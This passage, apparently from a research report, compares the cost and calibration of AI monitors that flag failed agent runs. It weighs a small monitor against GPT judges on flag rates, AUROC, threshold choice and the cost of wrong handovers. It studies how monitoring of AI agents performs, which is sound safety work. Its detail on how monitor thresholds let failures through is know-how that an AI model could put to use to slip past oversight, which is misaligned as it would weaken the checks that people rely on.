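Monitoring with GPT-5.6 Sol costs $33.20, which is less than the cost of two of the 25 wrong handovers it makes. Leaving out monitoring costs would not change the order of the four judges in either column, but a $10 change in the cost of a failure is enough to make the two best judges lose money.

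The small monitor looks safe here mainly because its threshold was cautious. Liang and colleagues set every threshold to flag about 5% of successful runs, but on these tasks the small monitor flagged 1% and the GPT judges flagged 8% to 10%. Its AUROC was close to theirs, so with a looser threshold it might have caught about as many failures and interrupted about as many good runs as they did, at about 1/75 of the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol.
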